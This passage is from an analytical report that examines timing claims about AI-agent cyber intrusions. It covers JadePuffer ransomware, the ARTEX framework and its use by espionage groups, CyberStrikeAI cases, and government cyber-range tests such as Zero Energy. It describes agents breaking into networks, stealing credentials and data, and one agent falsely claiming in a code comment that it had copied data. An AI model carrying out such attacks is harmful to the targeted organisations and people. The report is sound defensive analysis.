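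Clark gives no duration for the whole attack or for the "compressed window" in which the agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code. Some of the agent's behaviour recurred in sessions weeks apart.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company network | Probably the break-in | Probably the takeover of the company's AI services | Under 10 hours |
| JadePuffer, one repair | Failed login | Agent sends the corrected code | 31 seconds |
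| JadePuffer, the same repair | Failed login | Successful login | 42 seconds |
| JadePuffer, whole attack | First access | Ransom demand | Not published |

The repair took 31 seconds, which is good evidence that no person wrote it. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find its cause and write 15 lines of code. Sysdig didn't time anyone, but the argument is convincing. The agent's code was also full of comments explaining its choices, including which databases were likely to bring the best return. A person could have approved some steps with a single word, as GTG-1002's operators did, but gaps of 11 to 19 seconds leave little time to read the results first.

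It is much less clear who chose the target, because Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions. The agent logged in to the database server with administrator credentials that Sysdig never saw it collect, so the operator may have supplied them along with the server's address. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who objected that a human was still directing the model. Unit 42's DeGrippo also said, after the JadePuffer report, that fully agentic attacks were close but had not yet arrived.

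The Langflow machine may have been a decoy. Clark mentions text planted for the agent to find and a file captured "inside the jail", which suggests that Sysdig set the machine up to watch intruders. If so, the agent's success there shows little about how it would cope with a company's real defences.

The attack failed as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The Bitcoin address in the ransom demand appears as an example in developer documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet. Clark could not tell whether the model had produced the address from memory or the operator had provided it.

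Walton took the lost key as a sign of an unskilled operator, but *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow machine later in July with a purpose-built ransomware program. This program locks files in a way the operator can reverse. When it failed to download, the agent wrote a series of scripts to deliver it by another route, each correcting a fault in the one before. The agent had a complete version in about five and a half minutes. Clark does not say how long the ransomware itself took to write, but sees signs that the operator was developing reusable tools between campaigns.

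## ARTEX: a public tool and privileged access in under three hours

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website for sharing code. ARTEX is an agentic framework for penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. Its release meant that intruders could download a framework instead of building one. The GTG-1002 group had to develop its own before it could attack anyone, and JadePuffer's operator seemed to be building up a set of reusable tools.

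On 13 November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that some intrusions using the tool had gone from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control or close to it) in under three hours.

### Release, misuse and withdrawal

Security testers and criminals began using ARTEX at about the same time. In September, it won the Chinese technology company Baidu's contest for attack agents, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Wiz. The FBI says malicious use began by August. Traces of the tool appeared in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October.

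Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used ARTEX to speed up reconnaissance, password attacks and the exploitation of web applications, all of which they were already doing. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes its adoption by espionage groups. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then running the agents on the stolen accounts to look for more credentials.

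Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings on the South Korean attacks. The developer wrote that ARTEX was meant for learning and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and promised not to release any more public versions. According to Wiz, other GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 copies. An English translation appeared the same day. The FBI also mentions a commercial version.

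### What a count of consoles can show

Operators run ARTEX on their own servers and control it through a web page called a console. Many leave the console open to the internet, where researchers can find it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports the latest count, in which the security company Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles that appeared between 1 June and 24 November, 90% of them after ARTEX was withdrawn. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after 8 October. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data.

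The FBI's figure for early November is much lower, at just over 1,600. It comes from another company, Censys. Intezer counted every console that appeared over almost six months, which probably explains part of the gap.

These numbers are good evidence that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but they don't show that the withdrawal made the spread worse, because news of the bank attacks was also drawing attention to the tool in the same week.

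The count also doesn't measure the number of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and consoles behind a firewall are missing. Intezer counted internet addresses, so an operator who changes servers appears more than once. The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, and an operator who changed servers that often from 8 October to 24 November would be counted about six times (47 / 8). An installed console may also never have been used in a successful break-in, let alone a fast one.

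### How ARTEX divides the work

The operator enters a target and a goal in ordinary language. A coordinating agent, the planner, assigns each step to specialised worker agents, which carry it out with conventional security tools. Every result goes into a shared graph, a map of the systems, weaknesses and other findings so far, and the planner uses it to choose the next step.

At Tarnfield, the goal might be to get the pump drawings. One worker would list the company's public systems and add the gateway to the graph. The planner might then send a second worker to examine the gateway while a third looked into Tarnfield's suppliers. If the second worker found a password, the planner could immediately have a worker test it elsewhere, without the operator having to read anything.

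ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one, which can be a leading American model such as Claude or GPT. The FBI says Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, are the most common on the attacker-controlled installations that investigators have examined. These models are cheap and capable enough, and show few safeguards against this kind of use.

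A cheap model may be enough because the method relies so heavily on repetition. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that such frameworks get in through persistence and many attempts, without needing new exploits. An agent that tries 500 things and adjusts after each failure needs only one to work, as long as nobody blocks it first.

The choice of model also affects what outsiders can learn about speed. When an operator uses a Chinese model, Western investigators usually lack the kind of records Anthropic had for GTG-1002 and must rely on the victims' logs or a server the operator left exposed.

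ARTEX also removes most of the preparation work that the GTG-1002 timings left out, because its users only have to install a framework instead of building one. The FBI warns that people with minimal technical skill can now run complex operations against several targets at once. These people may save more time preparing for the break-in than carrying it out.

### Where the three hours come from

The FBI took the three-hour figure from a source that its alert also cites for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. The figure almost certainly comes from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, because the alert's wording closely matches accounts of that report. The report covers a single group, Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The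 group has been active since 2021 and began using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations in September 2026.

It is unclear how many of these intrusions took less than three hours, because none of the sources gives a number. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft found "multiple instances". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* says "some", as does the FBI. Coker (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Microsoft*, makes the stronger claim of "often".

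Microsoft adds that most of the group's attempts failed, so the share of intrusions that took less than three hours depends on whether it is calculated from all targets or only from successful attempts. In a hypothetical case where Storm-0940 targeted 300 organisations, got privileged access at 30 and needed less than three hours at 10, the fast intrusions would be a third of the successes but only about 3% of the targets.

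The starting point is also ambiguous, because "initial targeting" could mean the moment the operator names a target or the first contact with its systems. As the Tarnfield case showed, this choice can change the measured time by days.

Even so, Microsoft's measurement covers more of the work than Sysdig's eight minutes, which began when the intruder already held a working key. But it ends at privileged access, which is a step towards Storm-0940's main goal of stealing data, so the three hours are not a time to objective.

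Microsoft attributes the pace partly to agents working through nights, weekends and holidays and trying several routes at once. But neither Greig's account of Microsoft's findings nor the FBI's summary gives the time Storm-0940 needed for the same work before it used ARTEX, so the three-hour figure can't be used to calculate a speed-up. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders that Google and Mandiant published on 30 October, describes a new kind of "machine-speed" intrusion, a term that doesn't specify a duration.

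More precise timings are available for an intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI, a similar public framework. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises Microsoft's analysis of the intrusion, which targeted an internet provider. The intruder was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, and had planted hidden control pages on three neighbouring servers by minute 13. Defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours. Microsoft cautions that these timings leave out any preparation before the first recorded event. Because they involve a different tool, they support the FBI's general point about such frameworks but not the three-hour figure.

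### The South Korean financial institutions

The South Korean attacks made ARTEX widely known. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, describes a targeted campaign in which the intruder stole data. According to Coker, CrowdStrike believes that the intruder was based in China and that ARTEX helped to find weaknesses and compromise particular services. The FBI describes the attacks as financially motivated and says the intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

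The case shows that intruders using ARTEX can get as far as exfiltration at organisations they chose in advance, and banks tend to spend more on security than most. It adds little on speed, because neither Coker nor the FBI's summary gives the length of any break-in, and "late September" dates the attacks only to within a week or two. A large theft need not have been quick. If one poorly protected service held all 67,000 records, the intruders could have spent weeks searching and then copied them in minutes.

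ARTEX needs a person to set the goal, and somebody picked South Korean finance as the target. It is unclear from these accounts whether the operator also chose the services to attack or approved the thefts.

### ConnectWise and its customers

Many ConnectWise customers are firms that run IT for other companies. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies data from its users' Microsoft 365 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's own area within Microsoft's cloud), so it needs standing permission to enter each tenant. An intruder who steals the service's credentials can try to use the same permission.

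Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that Storm-0940 began by guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed.

| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–14 | Storm-0940 guesses passwords at eight organisations, without success |
| 15 | The group turns to ConnectWise, which notices suspicious activity the same day |
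| 17 | ConnectWise discovers unauthorised access to the credentials of its backup applications and takes services offline |
| 21 | Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940 |
| 21–22 | ConnectWise starts to restore its backup service in phases |

After password guessing failed, the agents used the stolen application credentials to sign in as the backup service, which did not require any user's password. In some tenants, they then explored the user directory, added their own credentials so they could return, and changed accounts and privileged roles.

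The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Coker and Tom's Hardware describe the same figure as the number of tenants where the group tried to sign in. Their reading is safer because Microsoft found follow-up activity in "multiple" customer environments but did not say how many the group had compromised. Microsoft also noted that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the intruder stole anything.

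Microsoft also gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, which may describe the earlier password-guessing campaign. Kapko gives 2,900 failures per minute as that campaign's peak. Much of the coverage presents Microsoft's figure as the speed of the attack on ConnectWise's customers, but it would be a surprising coincidence if both had reached exactly the same speed.

Either way, 2,900 guesses a minute is a peak rate. The 151,000 guesses would have taken 52 minutes at that rate, but they were spread over four days, an average of about 26 a minute. Nearly 98% of the responses were notices that the account was locked, and a locked account normally refuses even the right password. The attack therefore probably reached the most impressive speed in the case on guesses that could not have worked. An ordinary script could have made the same guesses.

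Coker lists ConnectWise among the organisations where Storm-0940 obtained privileged access, "often" in less than three hours, but doesn't say whether it was that fast at ConnectWise. If the group first approached the company on 15 October, it could have obtained the credentials that afternoon or as late as the 17th.

Microsoft describes the agents as acting on behalf of Storm-0940 and says that ARTEX needs little human interaction. Press accounts of Microsoft's findings include no count of instructions or approval points like the one Anthropic gave for GTG-1002. The most important decision was to stop guessing passwords and target a supplier that many organisations already trusted. An experienced operator could easily have made that decision, and perhaps the planner could have too. Knowing which of them made it would reveal more about the agents' independence than the number of sign-ins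 does.

### Noisy, but possibly too fast

ARTEX is conspicuous because its agents send bursts of requests, retry what fails and leave recognisable traces. The BRICKSTORM spies avoided such activity because it would have lost them months of access. The FBI assesses that ARTEX's activity may well trigger alerts, but that the attack can reach its objective before defenders coordinate a response. Amazon executives make a similar argument in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

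An intruder detected within minutes can still succeed if the response is slow. Suppose an agent begins probing Tarnfield at 01:00 and sets off an alarm at 01:05. The analyst on call opens it at 01:45 and spends 45 minutes checking whether the company has ordered a security test. At 02:30 she phones the only manager allowed to disconnect the gateway, and he calls back at 03:30. The agent gets administrator access at 03:50, while the two of them are still discussing which staff would lose their connection.

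ConnectWise had a similar but longer delay. The company noticed something suspicious on 15 October and found the unauthorised access on the 17th, between one and three days later. That is respectable for an investigation, but at least eight times as long as a three-hour intrusion.

Blocking the attacker's addresses delays an intrusion only briefly, since agents have replaced blocked addresses within minutes, according to ReversingLabs research cited by The Hacker News. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the FBI has started a 90-day campaign, Countershift, to help organisations defend themselves against intrusions this fast.

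Automatic defences worked better. Account lockouts stopped the password guessing without human intervention. According to the FBI, endpoint protection, the security software on individual machines, blocked four techniques that agents used to try to move laterally to domain controllers. But the FBI's list combines evidence from many intrusions, and it also includes the theft of a master key from a domain, so endpoint protection may not have worked everywhere. It also doesn't stop an intruder who signs in to a cloud service with valid credentials, which is how Storm-0940 got into the tenants of ConnectWise's customers.

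## VAPOR PANDA: espionage against more than 200 organisations in 11 days

In October 2026, a Chinese espionage group used the ARTEX framework to attack many organisations at the same time. CrowdStrike reported on 29 October that the group, which it calls VAPOR PANDA, was running ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes more than 200 targets from 17 October onwards.

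CrowdStrike got an unusually detailed view of the operation because the group carelessly let its controller, the server that ran the agents, intermittently expose tools, target lists and transcripts of the agents' work. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group used this one controller to attack organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. No government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings when Bot Mutiny wrote in early November.

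The group targeted organisations of obvious intelligence value, including foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications providers, think tanks, and American defence and semiconductor companies. It got furthest at two Latin American foreign ministries, where CrowdStrike describes extensive intrusions. It also compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East and probably a third foreign ministry.

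### Nine victims or 140

CrowdStrike confirmed that VAPOR PANDA was active inside the networks of nine organisations, slightly under 4.5% of its more than 200 targets. The group installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY, scanned the networks and tried passwords on other accounts. At at least 12 other organisations, CrowdStrike saw the group guessing passwords or scanning for credentials.

The press article *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives a much higher figure of about 140 compromised targets. CrowdStrike had told CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in.

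Both figures could be right if most of the 140 break-ins stopped at a first foothold. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on intruders, told Kapko how little effort the group needed to plant web shells (hidden control pages) at many targets. A group that plants them in October can return to the targets that interest it in December. But Kapko doesn't say how many of the 140 break-ins CrowdStrike had confirmed, so nine is the safer number for intrusions that went further.

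The nine may also be an undercount, because CrowdStrike can see the most on machines that run its security software, and the operator told the agents to look for machines without it.

VAPOR PANDA had more than twice as many victims as GTG-1002, although its confirmed success rate was about a third of the 13% that VentureBeat's count implies for GTG-1002. A low success rate matters little to an operator who can add another hundred targets with almost no extra effort.

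### 1,500 commands an hour

Meyers also told Kapko that in the 15 years CrowdStrike has tracked intruders working by hand, they typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026) describes this as "more than 37 times" the human rate (1,500 / 40 = 37.5).

The comparison comes from an interview, and *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), which goes through CrowdStrike's report in detail, attributes both rates to comments to the press. Meyers didn't explain how CrowdStrike arrived at 40, for example whether it counted the time an operator spent reading output or away from the keyboard. He gave ARTEX's rate as one it could exceed, so that figure may describe its busiest hours.

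The human rate depends heavily on how pauses are counted. Unit 42's human median of 23.9 seconds between commands would be about 150 commands an hour if the person took no longer breaks. A rate of 1,500 commands an hour is only ten times as fast as that.

The 1,500 commands an hour, like GTG-1002's request rate, may combine the work of agents on several networks. Kapko reports requests as often as every ten seconds, and five agents working at that pace would send 1,800 an hour. Spread evenly over 200 targets, 1,500 commands an hour would be 7.5 per target, less than a fifth of what CrowdStrike expects from a person.

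Even against one target, the command rate can rise far more than the time to objective falls. Suppose a person needs 200 commands to reach Tarnfield's drawings. At 40 an hour, that takes five hours. The agents follow more dead ends and need 3,000 commands, which takes two hours at 1,500 an hour. Their command rate is 37.5 times as high, but this cuts the time by a factor of only 2.5. If both also have to wait 24 hours for an administrator to log in, the person takes 29 hours and the agents take 26.

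### What the operator told the agents

The transcripts label some messages "human instruction", in Chinese, with times in China's time zone. According to Bot Mutiny, the operator used these messages to tell the agents to write web shells and extract domain administrators' passwords. The agents worked out how to do this themselves, trying several routes at once and switching to another when one failed.

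*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how one agent used familiar techniques against a pharmaceutical company. The agent combined two weaknesses to get into the company's cloud, then worked its way up to an administrator account for the whole business.

The operator also decided how to avoid being noticed. At a global pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to find Windows machines that did not run Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software. Trent points out that the operator asked them only to concentrate on those machines, not to defeat Falcon. The BRICKSTORM spies had also favoured equipment that security software didn't cover. Checking every machine for Falcon takes extra commands and doesn't bring the intruder any closer to the data, but it may give the intruder more time inside the network.

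The operator's knowledge mattered most at a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to get administrator access and read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, it found remote-access settings. It used these and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak to reach the internal network.

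The agent may have done its part quickly, but someone first had to obtain the directory and the leaked key, and the 11 days do not include that work. An operator with the same framework but without such files would have needed another way in.

The accounts of the transcripts don't include the number of instructions or how long the agents waited for them, so there is no figure for VAPOR PANDA comparable to Anthropic's review times for GTG-1002.

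### 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion

In a single intrusion, the planning agents alone took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. CrowdStrike, quoted by The Hacker News, sees this as a sign of how much of the activity was automated and infers that the whole operation used far more tokens.

An agentic framework typically resends much of the same material to the model with each request, which can include the goal, the recent history and the findings so far, so the total is less extraordinary than it looks. If each planning request contained 100,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, 1.4 billion tokens would amount to 14,000 requests. That is one request every 68 seconds over 11 days, or one every six seconds over a single day. The token count is consistent with either duration, so it can't show how long the intrusion took.

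At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, the planning would have cost $280, which helps explain why the group could afford so many targets.

### Many targets at once

CrowdStrike concluded, as quoted by The Hacker News, that ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand. That conclusion doesn't address the speed of individual intrusions. The published accounts give no time from initial access to theft for any of the nine confirmed victims, so each of those intrusions could have lasted most of the 11 days.

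An operator can complete far more intrusions without any of them getting shorter. Suppose breaking into a ministry takes five days, with or without agents, because the intruder has to wait for people there to log in. An operator who types the commands can manage two intrusions at a time and finish four in ten days, while one who supervises agents can manage 20 at a time and finish 40. Either way, each ministry has five days to notice.

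The operator's attention also limits how far each intrusion can go. One person working eight hours a day for 11 days has 88 hours, or about 26 minutes for each of 200 targets. If half of that time went to the nine confirmed victims, each would get almost five hours, and the other targets would get about 14 minutes each. VAPOR PANDA may have had several operators, but they would still have had to choose which footholds to follow up. This could be one reason so few of the reported break-ins led to confirmed activity inside the network.

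In another ARTEX case, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that reports security flaws, said an agent had attacked its network in September. By its account, relayed by Bot Mutiny, the agent used two zero-days and went from initial access to full control of a system in 12 minutes. The attack also involved more than 450,000 requests. Many of them probably came before the break-in or after the takeover, since fitting them all into 12 minutes would take more than 625 a second.

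American officials have since described a pattern closer to VAPOR PANDA's. They think AI most likely enabled several intrusions into government networks in quick succession, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), but they did not say how long each break-in took. The article does not link these breaches to VAPOR PANDA. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, said that intruders who move this fast give up stealth and depth.

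CrowdStrike told Kapko that it saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Some of the increase may come from analysts getting better at recognising these attacks.

### CyberStrikeAI in Japan, Africa and Latin America

Two other security companies published cases involving CyberStrikeAI, the public framework used in the internet provider intrusion that Microsoft timed to the minute. One case mostly shows the breadth of the attacks, and the other includes the stage-by-stage timings that are missing for VAPOR PANDA's campaign.

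The first comes from TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, which examined three attackers' exposed servers. The Hacker News summarises its findings in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In October 2026, one operator used CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents. They tested for weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format.

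Testing for a weakness is an early stage of an intrusion, so the 19 organisations are closer to the more than 200 that VAPOR PANDA targeted than to its nine confirmed victims. TrendAI describes theft in its second case, a 24-day campaign led by a person who used a model to help with planning and tools. The stolen data included land records, passwords and email data from a mapping server that still had its default login. In the third case, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools.

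Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) stresses that attackers still get in mainly through outdated systems and configuration mistakes. Agents can check for these at many organisations at once. Unit 42 similarly found that, in a campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator, a DeepSeek agent looked for targets and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published the second CyberStrikeAI case on 2 November, in which Chinese-speaking operators attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Zorz gives the timings.

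| Stage | Carried out by | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance after a break-in through a database server | People | About a day |
| No activity | Nobody | Two weeks |
| Securing access and exploring the first machine | Agent | Two minutes |
| Mapping the network's machines and accounts | Agent | About five hours |
| Lateral movement, credential theft and copying a database, a few days later | Agent | Under an hour |
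| From the agent's installation to control of administrator accounts | Agent, directed by people | Three to four days |

The last row covers the whole period in which the agent was in use, including the shorter stages above it. The headline of ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) gave only the shortest substantial stage, a data theft "in under 60 minutes". The same intrusion took at least 18 days from the break-in, more than 400 times as long.

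Much of the difference is the two weeks of silence, which had nothing to do with the agent's speed. After the operators installed the agent, the timed stages took only about six hours in total, or 6% to 8% of the three to four days, so an agent twice as fast would have saved about three hours. Zorz doesn't say what filled the rest. The operators' server restarted mostly during business hours, so the agent may have spent much of that time waiting for someone to come back to work.

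## Controlled tests of agents on multi-stage attacks

In Kaspersky's case, most of the agent's three to four days are unaccounted for. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the testers decide when the agent starts and what counts as finishing, and can record everything in between. They can also repeat the attack to see how much its duration varies, and they sometimes give people the same task for comparison.

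Many tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network that testers build for agents to attack. The agents usually work without an operator, so the recorded times mostly reflect the speed of the agents and their tools.

### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate parts, according to The Decoder. The agent starts inside the network without credentials. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent's goal as copying sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement.

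At Tarnfield, the equivalent would be the steps from the gateway to the theft of the drawings. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the whole sequence. That figure measures the size of the job, not how long a model runs.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher results for a newer version of the same model.

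| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | Not given |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, but the runs varied widely. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, and the other seven averaged about 18. An agent that stops at step 18 may have collected many passwords but has not reached the database.

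Ten attempts are also too few to rank models that score close together. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of its ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to the newer Mythos Preview is much harder to attribute to luck. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial systems, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

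A low success rate also slows an intruder down. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of ten needs 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 attempts on average. If each attempt took eight hours, a figure chosen for illustration, an intruder running them one after another would wait about 27 hours on average for a success. At six out of ten, the wait would be about 13 hours. Running the attempts in parallel would shorten it, but on a real network every extra attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

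### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route that AISI planted for the agents to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run.

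The network has separate sections for the company's offices, its administrators and its research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, and security software protects individual machines. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

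The agents started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but held no credentials. AISI gave them only a goal, which was to recover a stored form of the password for the main administrator account in the research section.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
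| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of reliability on this range, but not that a model would always succeed. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used this time, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took almost three times as long. At the median speed, an agent that started at 18:00, when Tarnfield's staff go home, would finish at 09:24 the next morning.

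An intruder could try to get the fastest time by running 12 copies of the model at once and stopping when one succeeds. AISI must have run some of its 12 attempts in parallel, because they lasted at least 124 hours in total and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on only four days (96 hours), from 10 to 13 November. At least six attempts took the median time of 15.4 hours or longer, and the rest took at least 5.3 hours each (6 × 15.4 + 6 × 5.3 = 124).

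Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. To measure a speed-up, AISI would have to give human attackers the same network and goal.

The timing also started later in the intrusion than AISI had planned, because a mistake in the set-up let the agents reach internal systems from the beginning. AISI treats this as equivalent to the attacker already having a foothold, so the 15.4 hours are closer to a time from initial access than to a time from the first look at the target. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

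The measured time ended before any files were stolen. An intruder who controlled the research section could probably find the valuable files quickly, but copying them out unnoticed might take much longer.

The agents spent part of the time on their own research, forming and testing hypotheses about the protected services and building or repairing tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. A real intruder could keep the tools and might get through a similar network much faster if its software had the same weaknesses.

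### Human hours and running time

AISI's two reports estimate how long The Last Ones would take a human, but they measure the models' progress in tokens and give no running time. Zero Energy has running times, but for a different network. The 20-hour human estimate and the 15.4-hour running time therefore can't be used to calculate a speed-up, because they describe different jobs.

A model that completes a task that would take an expert 20 hours hasn't necessarily finished it faster. In the Zero Energy results, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 4.7 million an hour. At that pace, using all 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones would take about 21 hours, slightly longer than the expert's 20. Mythos Preview may have worked much faster or slower, or needed fewer tokens.

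Times for both a model and a human expert are available for one smaller task, a reverse-engineering problem, which involves working out what a program does without its source code. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and AISI put the time for a human expert at about 12 hours, so the model was roughly 70 times faster. That ratio is plausible for work that is mostly reading and reasoning. If it applied to The Last Ones, a model would finish in about 17 minutes, but an intrusion also involves scans, logins and dead ends that take time whether a person or a model carries it out.

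AISI also publishes a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A model with a longer time horizon can complete longer tasks on its own, but it doesn't necessarily work faster.

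The human times are also rough. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for those. Measured times also depend on the person, since an expert who knows the software may finish in an afternoon what takes a colleague two days.

### Twenty-five minutes, then three

Unit 42 tested agents on complete thefts in two much faster simulations. In May 2025, it reported that it had simulated a ransomware attack, with AI at every stage, that took 25 minutes from initial compromise to exfiltration (Unit 42, 2025). It called this a 100-fold increase in speed.

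The factor of 100 probably comes from Unit 42's own incident figures. In 2024, intruders took an average of two days to get from initial access to exfiltration, about 115 times as long as the simulation's 25 minutes. This compares a test that Unit 42 designed with the average of real intrusions, in which people slept, waited and looked around unfamiliar networks. Unit 42 also found that one in five real cases took less than an hour. The simulated attack was only 2.4 times as fast as a 60-minute theft.

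Unit 42 did not describe the simulated network, the number of attempts or any failures, so the 25 minutes could be a typical result or the best of many attempts.

Unit 42 gave a much fuller account of Zealot, the agentic framework it built after Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. A supervising agent keeps the goal and the complete record of the attack, and directs three specialists, one for mapping networks, one for attacking web applications and one for working inside cloud accounts. Each specialist has access only to its latest instruction, which keeps its task simple. Unit 42 had found that agents without a supervisor repeated each other's work and were hard to control.

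Unit 42 put Zealot on a machine in an isolated Google cloud environment that contained deliberate weaknesses, and told it in a few sentences to steal sensitive data from a database. The attack then went through four stages:

- The network specialist found a second, connected network and a web application running there.
- The application specialist exploited a weakness in that application and obtained a credential for the cloud account.
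- The cloud specialist listed the databases and picked one whose label suggested real business data, but the cloud service refused to let it read the contents.
- The same specialist copied the data into new storage, gave itself permission to read that storage and completed the theft.

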